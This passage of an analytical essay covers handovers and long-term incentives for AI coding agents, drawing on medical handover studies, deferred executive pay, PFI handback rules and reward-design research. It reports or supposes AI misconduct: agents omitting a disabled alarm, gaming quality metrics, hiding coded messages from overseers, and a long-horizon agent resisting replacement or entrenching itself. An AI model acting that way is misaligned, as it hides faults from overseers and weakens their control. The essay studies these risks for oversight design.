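Careful teams may be more likely to write instruction files. These teams probably also review their agents' code more strictly, and they may pay for better models. The projects with instruction files were also busier, with a median of 389 proposed changes, compared with 87 for projects without them. The method controls for fixed differences between projects, but not for differences in how carefully teams handle agents' code once it starts to arrive.

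The timing also complicates the main comparison, because only 3.8% of the projects with instruction files had added their first one before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that teams may write instructions because quality is already falling, in which case the files help more than the figures suggest. But teams whose projects were going well may also have had more time to write them. The estimates are also imprecise. If the two complexity figures were independent, chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

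Even if the files help, they cover only part of a handover. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never changed 74% of their AI files after adding them. A file that nobody updates can hold lasting rules, but a successor also needs to know current details, such as which refund is due on Friday. Writing a few pages of rules takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, though I wouldn't count on it to halve the growth in complexity.

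### I-PASS, the best-measured human handover

Hospitals have studied handovers more carefully than software companies have, because a doctor who goes home without mentioning something can harm a patient that night. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a programme called I-PASS among trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada.

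The letters stand for what each handover must include:

- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what to do if something goes wrong
- **S**ynthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor sums up what he or she has heard

The hospitals built this format into their written handover documents. Trainees attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role play, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback.

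At each hospital, the researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first measurement. Nurses looked for errors in patients' records, staff reports and daily surveys. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

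| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the length of spoken handovers barely changed (2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 after). Unpreventable harm, which better communication shouldn't affect, changed only slightly, and that change could easily be chance. This suggests that the other declines weren't caused by less thorough record-keeping, which might have lowered all three figures.

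The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers, so other improvements during those years could explain some of the fall. But the hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors clearly fell at only six. Without the hospital that improved most, the overall reduction would be about 17%. Because Starmer and colleagues introduced everything together, nobody can tell how much the incoming doctor's summary contributed compared with the training or the feedback.

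A later study of orthopaedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium among about 2,000 patients. Those outcomes depend on many things besides handovers, so this finding doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it is a reason not to expect too much. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that hospitals have widely adopted I-PASS and that its value for more experienced doctors needs further study.

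### A one-page handover for a payments system

An AI agent can use the same format without a workshop. Suppose an agent has run a company's payments system for three months, and a newer model will replace the agent this week. The outgoing agent's handover fits on one page.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current state | Payments and invoices are working. 23 of 40 files use the repaired order records, in a separate copy that is not yet live. |
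| Known fault | A customer who places two identical orders in one day receives only one invoice. |
| Unfinished work | Change the other 17 files. Send the refund for order 4417 by Friday. Answer the bank about its new file format by 30 June. |
| Reasons | The duplicate rule compares amounts and dates because order numbers are unreliable. Failed cards get three attempts because the card company charges for each one. |
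| What would reverse these choices | Remove the duplicate rule after the repaired records have run for 30 days without a repeated order number. Allow more attempts if the card company drops its fee. |
| Recurring jobs | Match payments to the bank statement every morning (successor). Send the quarterly tax report (finance manager). Renew the security certificate by 14 September (no owner). |

Someone has to take the certificate before the first agent leaves. The successor then explains its plan in its own words. If it plans to finish the 17 files and delete the duplicate rule the same afternoon, the first agent can point out that the rule has to stay for another 30 days. If the successor had only confirmed that it had read the page, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding until customers complained.

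The successor must also pass the system's automatic tests and a few exercises that the company chose in advance. On a copy of the system, it issues a refund, matches a day's payments to the bank statement and deals with a file that the bank has rejected. The company releases the first agent only after the successor has passed, so the two have to overlap. The emergency doctors in Chan's study overlapped too, and patients who came in near the end of one doctor's shift were often better off with a colleague who had already arrived.

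The explanation and the tests catch different mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 could state a sensible rule in YC-Bench and break it on the next turn, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee good work. A successor could pass every test without knowing why failed cards get only three attempts, and then raise the limit a week later. If the successor is a new session of the same model, it may make the same unstated assumptions as the first agent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the page is clear.

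### What the departing agent leaves out

Suppose that in its second week, the first agent disabled an alarm for failed refunds because it kept going off for no good reason. The agent meant to fix the alarm but never did, and the handover page doesn't mention that it is disabled. The successor can repeat the whole page back correctly and pass every test without learning this.

The omission needn't be dishonest. By the time the agent writes its handover, the second week may no longer be in its context window. Agents are also poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. An agent graded on how tidy its handover looks has a reason to hide shortcuts that will cause trouble. Rewarding it fully for its successor's results removes that reason, but the agent can still fail to recognise such a shortcut.

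The company should therefore check the page against the system. It can compare the code, settings and automatic jobs on the day the agent took over with those on the day it leaves. It can then ask the agent to explain every important difference that the page omits. This would reveal the missing alarm whether or not the agent remembered it. Checking the stated cash balance against the bank would have caught Sonnet 4.6's out-of-date figure.

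Some faults appear only when someone uses the system. In Anthropic's later project, a single agent built a tool for making video games that looked fine at first, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. A separate agent, clicking through the application as a user would, caught many such faults. Early versions of this checker, however, found real problems and then reasoned their way to approving the work anyway. Who should do such checking, and how independent they need to be, depends partly on the institution around the agent.

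The record can draw on what the agent did as well as what it chose to write. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes, and updates the agents' stored memories. A company can let it apply the updates automatically or review them first. For the payments system, a review of the second week's session might find the moment when the agent switched off the alarm.

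A successor can find out what an agent changed more easily than why. Comparing the settings would show that the alarm is off, but the successor would still have to guess whether switching it back on is safe. The agent should write down its reason when it makes the change in the second week, because its session may end before it can write a handover.

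## Scoring and paying for the condition left behind

A company that compares its payments system before and after an agent runs it can also base the agent's score on the difference, and it can do the same with a human manager's bonus. Both raise the terminal weight *w*. So do shares that an executive can't sell until years after retiring, and road contracts that require the road to have a certain amount of life left when the operator hands it back. All of these depend on someone's estimate of what the system is worth.

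Suppose the administrator of the billing program has one year left. Repairing the order records takes 100 hours and saves 30 hours before the administrator leaves and 210 afterwards, so the repair looks worthwhile to the administrator only if *w* is at least 0.33. The company promises a *w* of 0.5, which brings the counted savings to 30 hours plus half of 210, or 135 hours, more than the repair takes.

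But an appraiser who inspects the program on the last day may see only half of the remaining value, because the repaired records will matter most for features that nobody has requested yet. The administrator then expects credit for 52.5 hours instead of 105, and the total of 82.5 is less than the repair costs. If the appraiser sees a fraction *q* of the remaining value, the weight that affects the decision is

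$$w_{\text{effective}} = q\,w = 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The company could raise the promised weight to 0.67, or find an appraiser who sees two-thirds of the value. It could also postpone the appraisal, since each year another 30 hours of savings arrive and no longer need to be forecast. The table assumes that the appraiser sees all the savings to date and half of those still to come.

| Time of appraisal | Hours saved since departure | Hours still to be saved | Hours the administrator counts |
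|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 0 | 210 | 82.5 |
| Two years later | 60 | 150 | 97.5 |
| Three years later | 90 | 120 | 105 |
| Four years later | 120 | 90 | 112.5 |

A three-year wait is just long enough to justify the repair. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a payment due in three years is worth only 73% as much to the administrator today, so the company would have to add interest. It would also have to work out which savings came from the repair and which from the successor's own work.

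### Pay that arrives after an executive has left

Bhagat and Romano (2009), in *Reforming Executive Compensation*, proposed waits of about this length for executives. Executives would receive incentive pay only as shares and share options that they can't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving office, apart from 10 to 15% released earlier. They chose two years as the minimum because manipulated earnings usually unravel within one or two years. By four years, the medium-term results of a decision should be visible. Ordinary restricted shares typically vest after three years, and only if the executive is still employed, so a departing executive either already owns them outright or loses them.

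An alternative is the clawback, which makes executives return pay they have received. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required clawbacks in the United States when a firm had to correct its published accounts. These clawbacks need a specific trigger, and lawyers can argue for years over whether an error was serious or deliberate. Shares that the executive can't yet sell need no trigger, because they lose value if the profits turn out to be illusory. Bhagat and Romano also cite evidence that firms responded to the Act by raising fixed salaries and cutting incentive pay. A clawback can therefore lower *w* if it leads firms to pay more in a form that executives keep whatever happens.

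*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) derives the best contract for a chief executive who can avoid effort, save privately and inflate today's results at the expense of later ones. Under this contract, the firm puts the executive's expected pay into an account that holds cash and shares.

The first rule keeps enough of the account in shares to make working worthwhile. In their example, an executive with a $10 million salary can take a week's holiday, worth $600,000 to him, or work on a project that raises the firm's value by 10%. With $6 million of the salary in shares, working gains him $600,000, which matches the value of the holiday. If the share price then halves, his pay is worth $7 million and the holiday is worth $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to his shares. The account therefore uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy more shares, which restores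 his incentive to work without compensating him for the fall in price.

The second rule releases the account gradually, continuing after the executive retires. Income after retirement has to depend on the share price only because executives can inflate results. The stake must also grow over time, since an impatient executive discounts later losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trick that brings in $100 this year has to cost the executive more than $111 next year. Edmans and colleagues prefer this arrangement to clawbacks because it needs no board decision once it is set up. They also found that a longer wait isn't always better, because executives who bear more risk demand more pay.

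Evidence on whether such schemes work is mostly indirect. Bhagat and Romano knew of no listed company with exactly the plan they recommended. Investment fell when firms accelerated vesting in 2005, and Ladika and Sautner infer that longer vesting would raise it. The inference is reasonable, but the firms in their study only shortened vesting, and none extended it past an executive's departure.

There are suggestive cases on both sides. Until its chief executive, Hank Greenberg, left in 2005, the insurer AIG had a plan that paid out shares only at retirement. Greenberg, who has an obvious interest in saying so, says AIG began writing credit-default swaps (insurance against unpaid debts) in huge volumes only after that. Kerber and Rothacker report in *BofA's Moynihan Forced to Hold Stock Longer in New Pay Policy* that Chuck Prince, a former chief executive of Citigroup, held on to shares he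 had built up over about 30 years as they fell from $50 to less than $1 in the financial crisis. Prince still thought that executives should have such a stake. His case suggests that a high *w* can't help someone who misjudges the future.

Deferring pay also has side effects. Executives with most of their wealth in one company may become too cautious, especially near retirement, and may try to hedge the risk through private deals, which Bhagat and Romano would ban. Their pay also depends partly on their successors' decisions. Bhagat and Romano count this as an advantage because it gives executives a reason to choose successors carefully.

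The wait could also encourage people to leave early, since it starts only when they go, whereas ordinary unvested options tend to keep executives in their jobs. Bhagat and Romano think this worry is overblown, because a manager known for leaving quickly would find it harder to get the next job. In *Rethinking Restricted Equity*, Bhagat later suggested a wait of one to three years instead of two to four.

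### Handing back schools, hospitals and roads

A school has no share price, as a listed company does, so surveyors have to appraise it. Britain has done many such appraisals under the private finance initiative (PFI), which it used from the 1990s until 2018. A company formed for the purpose builds a school, hospital or road and maintains it, usually for 25 to 30 years, in return for regular payments from a public body. In most cases it then hands the asset over.

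The horizon problem is strong near the end of the contract because the company can pay investors whatever it saves on maintenance and will close soon after the contract expires. The banks that financed the building usually insist on proper upkeep, but the company has typically repaid them a year or two before the contract ends.

Handback rules are supposed to correct this. The contract sets the condition the asset must be in at handback, sometimes including its "residual life", the years of use it must have left. A surveyor inspects the asset and lists the necessary repairs and their cost. The public body keeps part of its last payments in a retention fund, and the company gets the money if it makes the repairs.

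The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) describes how these rules were working in England. The Office, which audits public spending, received survey answers about 75 contracts that had recently ended or would end within about seven years. Around a quarter of the contracts didn't mention the asset's condition at expiry. Of the nine public bodies that had already taken over assets and said how satisfied they were with them, four were dissatisfied.

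A retention fund works only if it holds enough to cover the repairs. Suppose the repairs would cost £3 million and the fund holds £2 million. The company can leave the work undone, lose the fund and still be £1 million better off. The public body can pursue the other £1 million as a debt, but the company may no longer exist. Of the 28 public bodies with such a fund, only 11 expected it to cover the repairs. Those without one mostly relied on withholding part of the regular payments, but one manager had no right to deduct anything for neglected repairs as long as the school building stayed open.

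About a third of the public bodies expected the final survey in the last twelve months of the contract, which leaves little time to make repairs or settle disputes. More than a third expected a dispute, usually over how much repair work was necessary. In one contract, the formal dispute procedure alone takes at least ten months.

The company can also make the appraisal harder. One company refused surveyors access to key parts of a school. Another disputed the findings of a surveyor the public body had chosen alone, and the public body later thought a joint appointment might have avoided the dispute. The ten largest investors own more than half of all PFI contracts, so they get a lot of practice at these negotiations, whereas 182 of the 328 public bodies involved have only one contract.

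Sometimes the appraiser has, in effect, a low *w* too. More than 300 PFI schools have become academies run by independent trusts. The local authority still administers the contract but won't own the school afterwards, so it has little incentive to pay for a thorough inspection.

Some of the remedies are simple. Eight road contracts lacked a method for calculating the residual life of certain assets, so Highways England, the public body responsible, wrote one and asked the companies to sign it before any dispute arose. The Office found one contract with a performance bond that lasts for five years after the contract expires and pays for repairs if defects appear in that time and the former operator caused them. Like shares that an executive can't sell until after leaving, the bond allows evidence from after the operator's departure to count.

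Official follow-up has focused on the public bodies' skills. A parliamentary committee questioned Treasury officials about the findings (House of Commons, 2021). The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *IPA Expiry Support Plan* offers guidance, training and expert advice. Better-prepared appraisers should see more of an asset's remaining value, which raises *q*, but they can't make up for a retention fund that is too small.

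### An appraiser inside the training loop

For an AI agent, the equivalent of deferred pay is a terminal-value term in the reward. Coding agents' rewards usually contain very little of this. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing reported problems and other signals only as support. Mehta and colleagues use a minimal terminal-value term, cutting the reward to zero if the agent breaks existing behaviour. The football score in FM-Bench goes further by counting the club's final net worth.

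Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used a second AI model as a grader when training Xiaomi's coding models. The model being trained attempts each task 16 times. Normally, every attempt that passes the tests would get the same credit. Here the grader examines all the attempts together, runs its own checks and ranks the ones that passed. It considers whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is precise and no larger than necessary, whether it has side effects, and whether it fits the existing code. Training then moves credit from the worse attempts to the better ones without changing the total.

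Suppose six of eight attempts at the duplicate-invoice ticket pass, three by adding a check and three by repairing the order records. Each passing attempt would normally get 0.25 credit, which is 1 minus the success rate. If the grader gives the repairs a factor of 1 and the checks a factor of 0.4, the average factor is 0.7. Each repair then gets 0.25 × 1/0.7 = 0.36, and each check gets 0.25 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.14.

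The grader could also reach the opposite verdict. Its rules favour fixing the root cause of a problem, but they put any "unrequested rewrite" in the lowest tier, with a factor of 0.2. A change to forty files might look like an unrequested rewrite when the ticket only mentions duplicate invoices.

The appraiser improved training. After 28 steps, the model trained with it solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long programming jobs. The same model trained on test results alone solved 50.2%, and its performance had already begun to decline. Claude Opus 5 then compared solutions to 30 of the tasks, and the passing ones from the model trained with the appraiser had an average win rate of about 70%. However, Opus used the same five criteria as the appraiser, and no one had built on the patches it judged.

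### Rewarding what the next task will need

Another approach is to reward the agent for how easily someone could do the next job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed this to stop agents from doing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. A broken vase matters partly because someone may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore added a reward for keeping future tasks achievable:

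$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb E\!\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is task *i*, and *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the fewest steps needed to do it from situation *s*. The value *V*ᵢ* is 1 if the task is already done and shrinks towards 0 as the number of steps grows. *D* is 1 when the current task ends. At earlier steps it is 1 − γ, which stands for the chance that the task stops there. The designer chooses β, the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, so β has much the same role as *w*.

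Suppose the next task is equally likely to be adding refunds or changing the logo on invoices, and γ is 0.9. The logo takes two steps either way. Refunds take ten steps if the agent only added a check, and three if it repaired the order records. When the ticket closes, the average value of future tasks is (0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²)/2 = 0.58 with the check and (0.9³ + 0.9²)/2 = 0.77 with the repair. If the extra work reduces the agent's reward for the ticket by 0.1, β has to be at least 0.53 to make the repair worthwhile.

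This reward can also make an agent interfere with other people. In one of the small grids that Krakovna and colleagues used for testing, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent took the sushi off the belt because no future task could involve it once it was eaten. An agent in charge of the billing program might stop a colleague from deleting an obsolete feature for the same reason.

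The researchers removed this incentive by comparing the agent's situation, *s*, with a baseline, *s*′, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. When outcomes are certain, the value of each future task becomes the smaller of *V*ᵢ(*s*) and *V*ᵢ(*s*′). The agent loses reward for making a future task harder than in the baseline, but gains nothing by saving sushi that someone would otherwise have eaten.

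The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode. In the last two grids, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing boxes into places where nobody could retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
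| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However, if the order records were already muddled when the agent arrived, it gets no reward for repairing them. Doing nothing leaves refunds ten steps away, and repairing the records brings that down to three, but the reward uses the smaller of the two values, which is the value of the do-nothing baseline. This version would discourage an agent from adding technical debt but give it no reason to reduce existing debt. One solution might be to use what a competent maintainer would have done as the baseline, although Krakovna and colleagues meant the baseline to represent what happens by default, not a good strategy.

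The method is also hard to scale up. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, and an approximate version still trapped about one box per episode. In a grid, every possible situation can count as an equally likely future task, but for a billing program, someone has to forecast which features customers will want. *Be Considerate* (2021) also notes that the reward measures the agent's own ability to do future tasks. The person who takes over might not understand code that the agent can extend in three steps.

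### Grading on a successor's results

A training program can also see how a successor handles the next task without waiting until year two. For example, it can give the agent's code to another agent the same night and ask it to add refunds.

The nearest working example rewards agents for leaving useful tools. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained an agent on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. While doing the first task, the agent can save a "skill", a short program that it can reuse in the second. If *r*¹ and *r*² are the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1, the reward for the first becomes

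$$R^1=r^1+\mathbf 1[r^1=1]\cdot\mathbf 1[r^2=1]\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{task 2 uses a skill from task 1}],$$

where each **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that completes the first task and leaves a skill that contributes to success on the second earns 2 instead of 1.

The trained agent completed all three related tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained in the usual way without a skill library. It also produced 59% less text. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the extra reward, because the first agent also had the library and had learned from examples by a stronger model. The two tasks were also very similar, so the agent could predict fairly well what its successor would need. *SkillRise* (2026) also trains agents across related tasks, and describes learning from the relationship between episodes as less explored.

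A trainer could grade the condition of a whole codebase by borrowing the design of SWE-Maintain, in which Pan and colleagues ran the same later task from an agent's code and from the developers' code. The terminal value would be the success rate from the agent's code minus the rate from the developers' code. The subtraction adjusts for tasks that are hard whatever code they start from.

A single comparison would be very noisy. If about half of all attempts succeed, each version needs around 200 attempts to reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 percentage points, and the average loss that Patel and colleagues found was only about 5.5 points. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over thousands of tasks, but every extra attempt takes more computing time. This is partly why the AppWorld experiment used chains of only two tasks.

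Some benchmarks already supply suitable sequences. *SWE-CI* (2026) derives each new requirement from the gap between the current code and a target version, so the effects of early changes carry over into later rounds. *MaintainCoder* (2025) changes a program's requirements after the agent has written it. It reports that a team of agents using standard design patterns improved success after such changes by more than 60%. Developers could use either setup to produce rewards as well as test scores.

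### Gamed appraisals

Once an agent's reward depends on an appraisal, the agent can increase its reward by improving the appraisal without improving the system. For example, if ten hours of cosmetic work made the order records look repaired on the last day, the agent would receive the same 52.5 hours of credit as for the real repair, with a tenth of the effort.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that models game any single automated measure of quality. Some produced fixes that satisfied code-scanning software but did not satisfy human reviewers. Others, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so most would have missed damage to the others.

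Kadam also re-ran several techniques with equal amounts of computing. One gave the model the scanner's warnings and asked it to try again. Its only advantage over the simpler method of generating several answers and picking the best was that its code had fewer warnings, and a separate AI judge rated that code lower for every model.

A successor is harder to fool than a scanner, because cosmetic changes don't make a later task, such as adding refunds, any easier. The trainer can choose the later tasks at random and keep them hidden so that the agent can't prepare for a specific one. The trainer can also postpone part of the appraisal, since cosmetic work produces no savings over the following three years.

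But if an agent's successor is the same model, successor grading could teach the agent to leave coded hints for it, or to write code that only that model can work with easily. In the loan experiment with MONA, ordinary training taught a model to pass an applicant's nationality to itself in coded wording. Using a different model or a person as the successor would help. Developers who followed MONA strictly would not let the successor's results affect the agent's reward at all.

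A compromise would be to train the appraiser on how earlier agents' repairs turned out, then have it judge new repairs before anyone builds on them. No agent would be rewarded for the later effects of its own actions. The drawback is that a repair unlike any in the record would get no credit.

### When training is already over

Deferred pay can change an executive's plans at once, but a deployed agent has already finished its training. Deferred scoring therefore affects agents only if someone uses the results.

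Scores for the condition an agent leaves behind can be used to train the next model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on the design of rewards for coding agents, calls users' feedback on real tasks especially valuable and describes learning from it continuously, instead of from old logs, as a goal. It also notes that tracing a final outcome back to particular decisions is hard. For example, if refunds prove difficult in year two, any of several agents' changes may be the cause.

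The company can also use the results to decide which agent gets the next contract, but it needs a record of what happened after each agent left. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) suggests tracking how much retries, monitoring, calls for human help and similar work cost on average per completed transaction. A rise in this cost after a handover may be a sign of hidden debt, but a change of model or new kinds of use can also cause it.

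Such records arrive late. If a model stays in service for about thirteen months, results from year two describe a model the company can no longer use, so they are useful only if the developer's newer models behave similarly. Choosing suppliers by these records can't influence the agent already at work, but it would still give developers a commercial reason to reward maintainable code in training.

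A trained model can behave differently if its memories, tools or instructions change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) envisages agents that treat all three as a versioned system, in which each change is kept, revised or undone depending on how later tasks go. If agents with a certain instruction repeatedly leave order records that block new features, the company can remove the instruction without retraining the model.

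Feedback can also reach the agent while it is still working. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), software checks the code after each turn in which the agent changes it, then inserts a short message naming any changed function that has become too complex or any changed lines that the tests skip. These messages arrive throughout the job, whereas the quality instructions that Orlanski and colleagues tried improved the first version of a program but didn't stop its quality from declining later. An agent can act on a message about a 240-line function without having any stake in the future. But the messages cover only what the software can measure, and Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity didn't predict which code would give the next agent trouble.

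## Who keeps the long view: the agent or the institution around it

A warning about a 240-line function can improve the work of an agent that doesn't care about next year, because someone else has already worked out that long functions cause trouble. A company could likewise rely on people, budgets and inspectors for all long-term judgement about its billing program. Or it could look for an agent that wants the program to run well in ten years and would shorten the function without a warning.

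### Should an agent care about year ten?

Much neglect happens in choices too small for anyone else to review. An agent that closes thirty tickets a day decides thirty times whether to patch a symptom or repair its cause. Checking each decision for ten minutes would take a person five hours a day. An agent that cared about the program's tenth year could make those choices well without supervision. It would also look after things that nobody had thought to measure, whereas Stein's managers cut the investments that investors couldn't see.

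Training may also produce long-term goals that developers never intended, as Carlsmith argues. If so, developers might do better to choose an agent's long-term goals than to hope it doesn't develop any.

Eric Drexler defends the opposite arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects very capable AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, and sees no need to combine them into one agent with lasting goals of its own. Planning can be one of those services. A company could ask one system tonight for three ten-year maintenance plans, ask another to find faults in them, and let its managers choose. Neither system would have a goal beyond finishing its task tonight, even though the plans cover ten years.

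The main reason to keep an agent's aims short-term is that an agent with long-term aims may count its own replacement as a loss. Suppose an agent expects the billing program to be worth $1 million to the company over ten years if it keeps running it, but only $800,000 under the newer model due to replace it. An agent that only wants to close tonight's ticket loses nothing when the new model arrives, but one that wants the program to do well for ten years expects a loss of $200,000. The second agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by hiding faults or making itself hard to replace.

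This agent needn't value its own survival to block a switch to a newer model. It may be right that the newer model would do worse, but it may also be overrating itself, and the company can't find out if the agent blocks the switch. Money, access and influence would help with almost any ten-year goal, so the agent has a reason to gather those too. If the company decides in year three to scrap the program and buy another, an agent devoted to the old one becomes an obstacle.

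An agent could instead care only about the condition of the program when it leaves, no matter who runs it next. That removes some of the conflict, but an agent with a half-finished repair on its last day could still leave the program in better condition by staying another week. Rewards that depend on later results create a different problem, because they give the agent a reason to influence who replaces it. Bhagat and Romano saw an advantage in deferred pay making executives choose their successors carefully, but a company probably wouldn't want its AI agent to have that incentive.

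Short-term aims also have a drawback, because people then have to plan ahead, and they may be leaving soon themselves. MONA has the same weakness, since training adds only as much foresight as the overseer has. Still, short-term aims seem safer for a billing program. A company can usually repair neglected code, but it may not be able to remove an agent that has made itself indispensable. The choice is harder for a water main, where neglect can also do permanent damage.

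AI companies' leaders argued publicly about a larger version of this question in November 2026. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Long-lived systems blur that distinction because a task such as running a city's water supply for ten years includes governing decisions, such as which districts get new pipes first.

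### Executives who stay too long

In human firms, long tenures carry their own risks. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Limbach, Schmid and Scholz followed 1,782 listed US firms from 1998 to 2011 and found that a firm's value first rises and then falls during a chief executive's time in office, peaking on average after about a decade. Value rises by an estimated 4.8% before the peak and falls by 5.1% over the same number of years afterwards.

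Executives who stay for twenty years differ from those who leave after five, so comparing them directly could mislead. Limbach and colleagues therefore also looked at executives' sudden deaths, because boards don't choose when these happen. Share prices tended to fall when the executive had served less than twelve years and to rise when the tenure was longer. Investors apparently thought that some firms were better off with a new leader.

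Limbach and colleagues suggest two causes. The business changes while the executive grows less willing to change with it, and the executive gains power over the board that is supposed to judge the results. The peak came after about nine years in the fastest-changing settings and fifteen in the most stable. Because the timing varies, they don't recommend the same term limit for every firm.

If handovers work well, a company probably loses less by replacing an AI agent than by replacing a person. Part of a long-serving executive's value is experience that leaves with them. If a model's weights stay fixed while it works, most of what it learns on the job is in its notes, which a successor can inherit. Its built-in knowledge also starts going out of date as soon as training ends, which reduces the value of keeping it.

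Agents could still entrench themselves, even without seeking power. An agent that has spent three years arranging tools, notes and code to suit its own habits may look irreplaceable because every newcomer struggles with that setup. The company would see only that each trial replacement did badly.

### Budgets, reserved decisions and inspections

Suppose a company reserves eight of its agent's forty weekly working hours only for upkeep. Upkeep then no longer competes with new tickets for time, which helps when the agent's score doesn't reflect long-term effects. But if the agent can't tell which repairs matter, it will waste those hours, so a more capable model or a person has to choose the work.

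The 100-hour repair to the order records would take twelve and a half weeks of these hours. Unused hours should carry over, because if they expired every Friday, the agent might fill them with small jobs, much as US agencies rushed to spend expiring money. Reserving hours for upkeep also wastes capacity when little needs repair, and it gives a busy manager a reason to relabel new features as upkeep.

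Some decisions should require a person's approval, especially those that are hard to undo and will outlast the agent, such as deleting old records, selling a building or taking out a long loan. Pejovich's workers gained by taking a 20-year loan for a machine that lasted 15 years. An agent could do the same to raise this year's profit unless the owners had to approve every long loan. Requiring approval also gives some protection against an agent with a bad long-term goal, which a maintenance budget can't do.

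Referring decisions to people uses up their time. If an agent refers 200 decisions a day and each deserves three minutes, reviewing them takes ten hours, so people will start approving them unread. Choosing which decisions to refer by price makes this worse, because managers would see every large but routine purchase and miss a cheap change that erases ten years of order history. A better test is how long the effects last and whether anyone could reverse them.

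Inspections can find neglect that the agent has hidden, forgotten or never noticed. British handback rules often left the final survey until the last year, when there was little time to fix anything, so unannounced inspections throughout the tenure should work better. Penalties also have to be larger the more neglect inspectors miss. If an AI supplier saves $1,000 each time its agent skips a repair, and inspectors find a quarter of the skipped repairs, the penalty has to exceed $4,000 for each one they find.

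The inspector should answer to whoever will own the system afterwards. An AI inspector should run on a different model from the agent, since two copies of the same model may overlook the same fault. Inspection costs money even when it finds nothing, and it works only if someone has the authority and budget to act on the report.

### Why overlapping terms can sustain cooperation

If everyone in a group leaves on the same known date, backward induction can prevent cooperation. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), the economist Jacques Crémer showed that cooperation can survive if members leave at different times, even though every member eventually leaves.

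Suppose four people maintain a shared system. Each stays for four years, and every January a newcomer replaces the longest-serving member. Whoever does a year of upkeep loses 3 points, and all four members, including that person, gain 2 points each. The person doing the upkeep ends up with a net loss of 1 point, so nobody would do it if only that year counted, even though the group gains 5 points overall.

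Suppose everyone does upkeep except the member in the final year. If anyone else shirks, all upkeep stops for good. When the three newer members work, all four members receive 6 points each, and the three who work lose 3 each.

| Year of stay | Points from now on if the member works until the final year | Points from now on if the member shirks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 | 4 |
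| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4 |

A member who shirks gets 4 points this year from the two members who still work, then nothing in later years. Working is better in each of a member's first three years. Members tolerate one idle colleague because they expect to have an easy final year themselves, while people who have yet to join do the work. If all four had started and finished together, backward induction would have left them all with nothing.

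Under this arrangement, one member in four still has the horizon problem. It also works only if the others notice who shirked and the shirker loses something when they respond. An agent scored only on tonight's tests loses nothing if its colleagues stop helping next year. Agents without memory would also need a record of who had done the upkeep.

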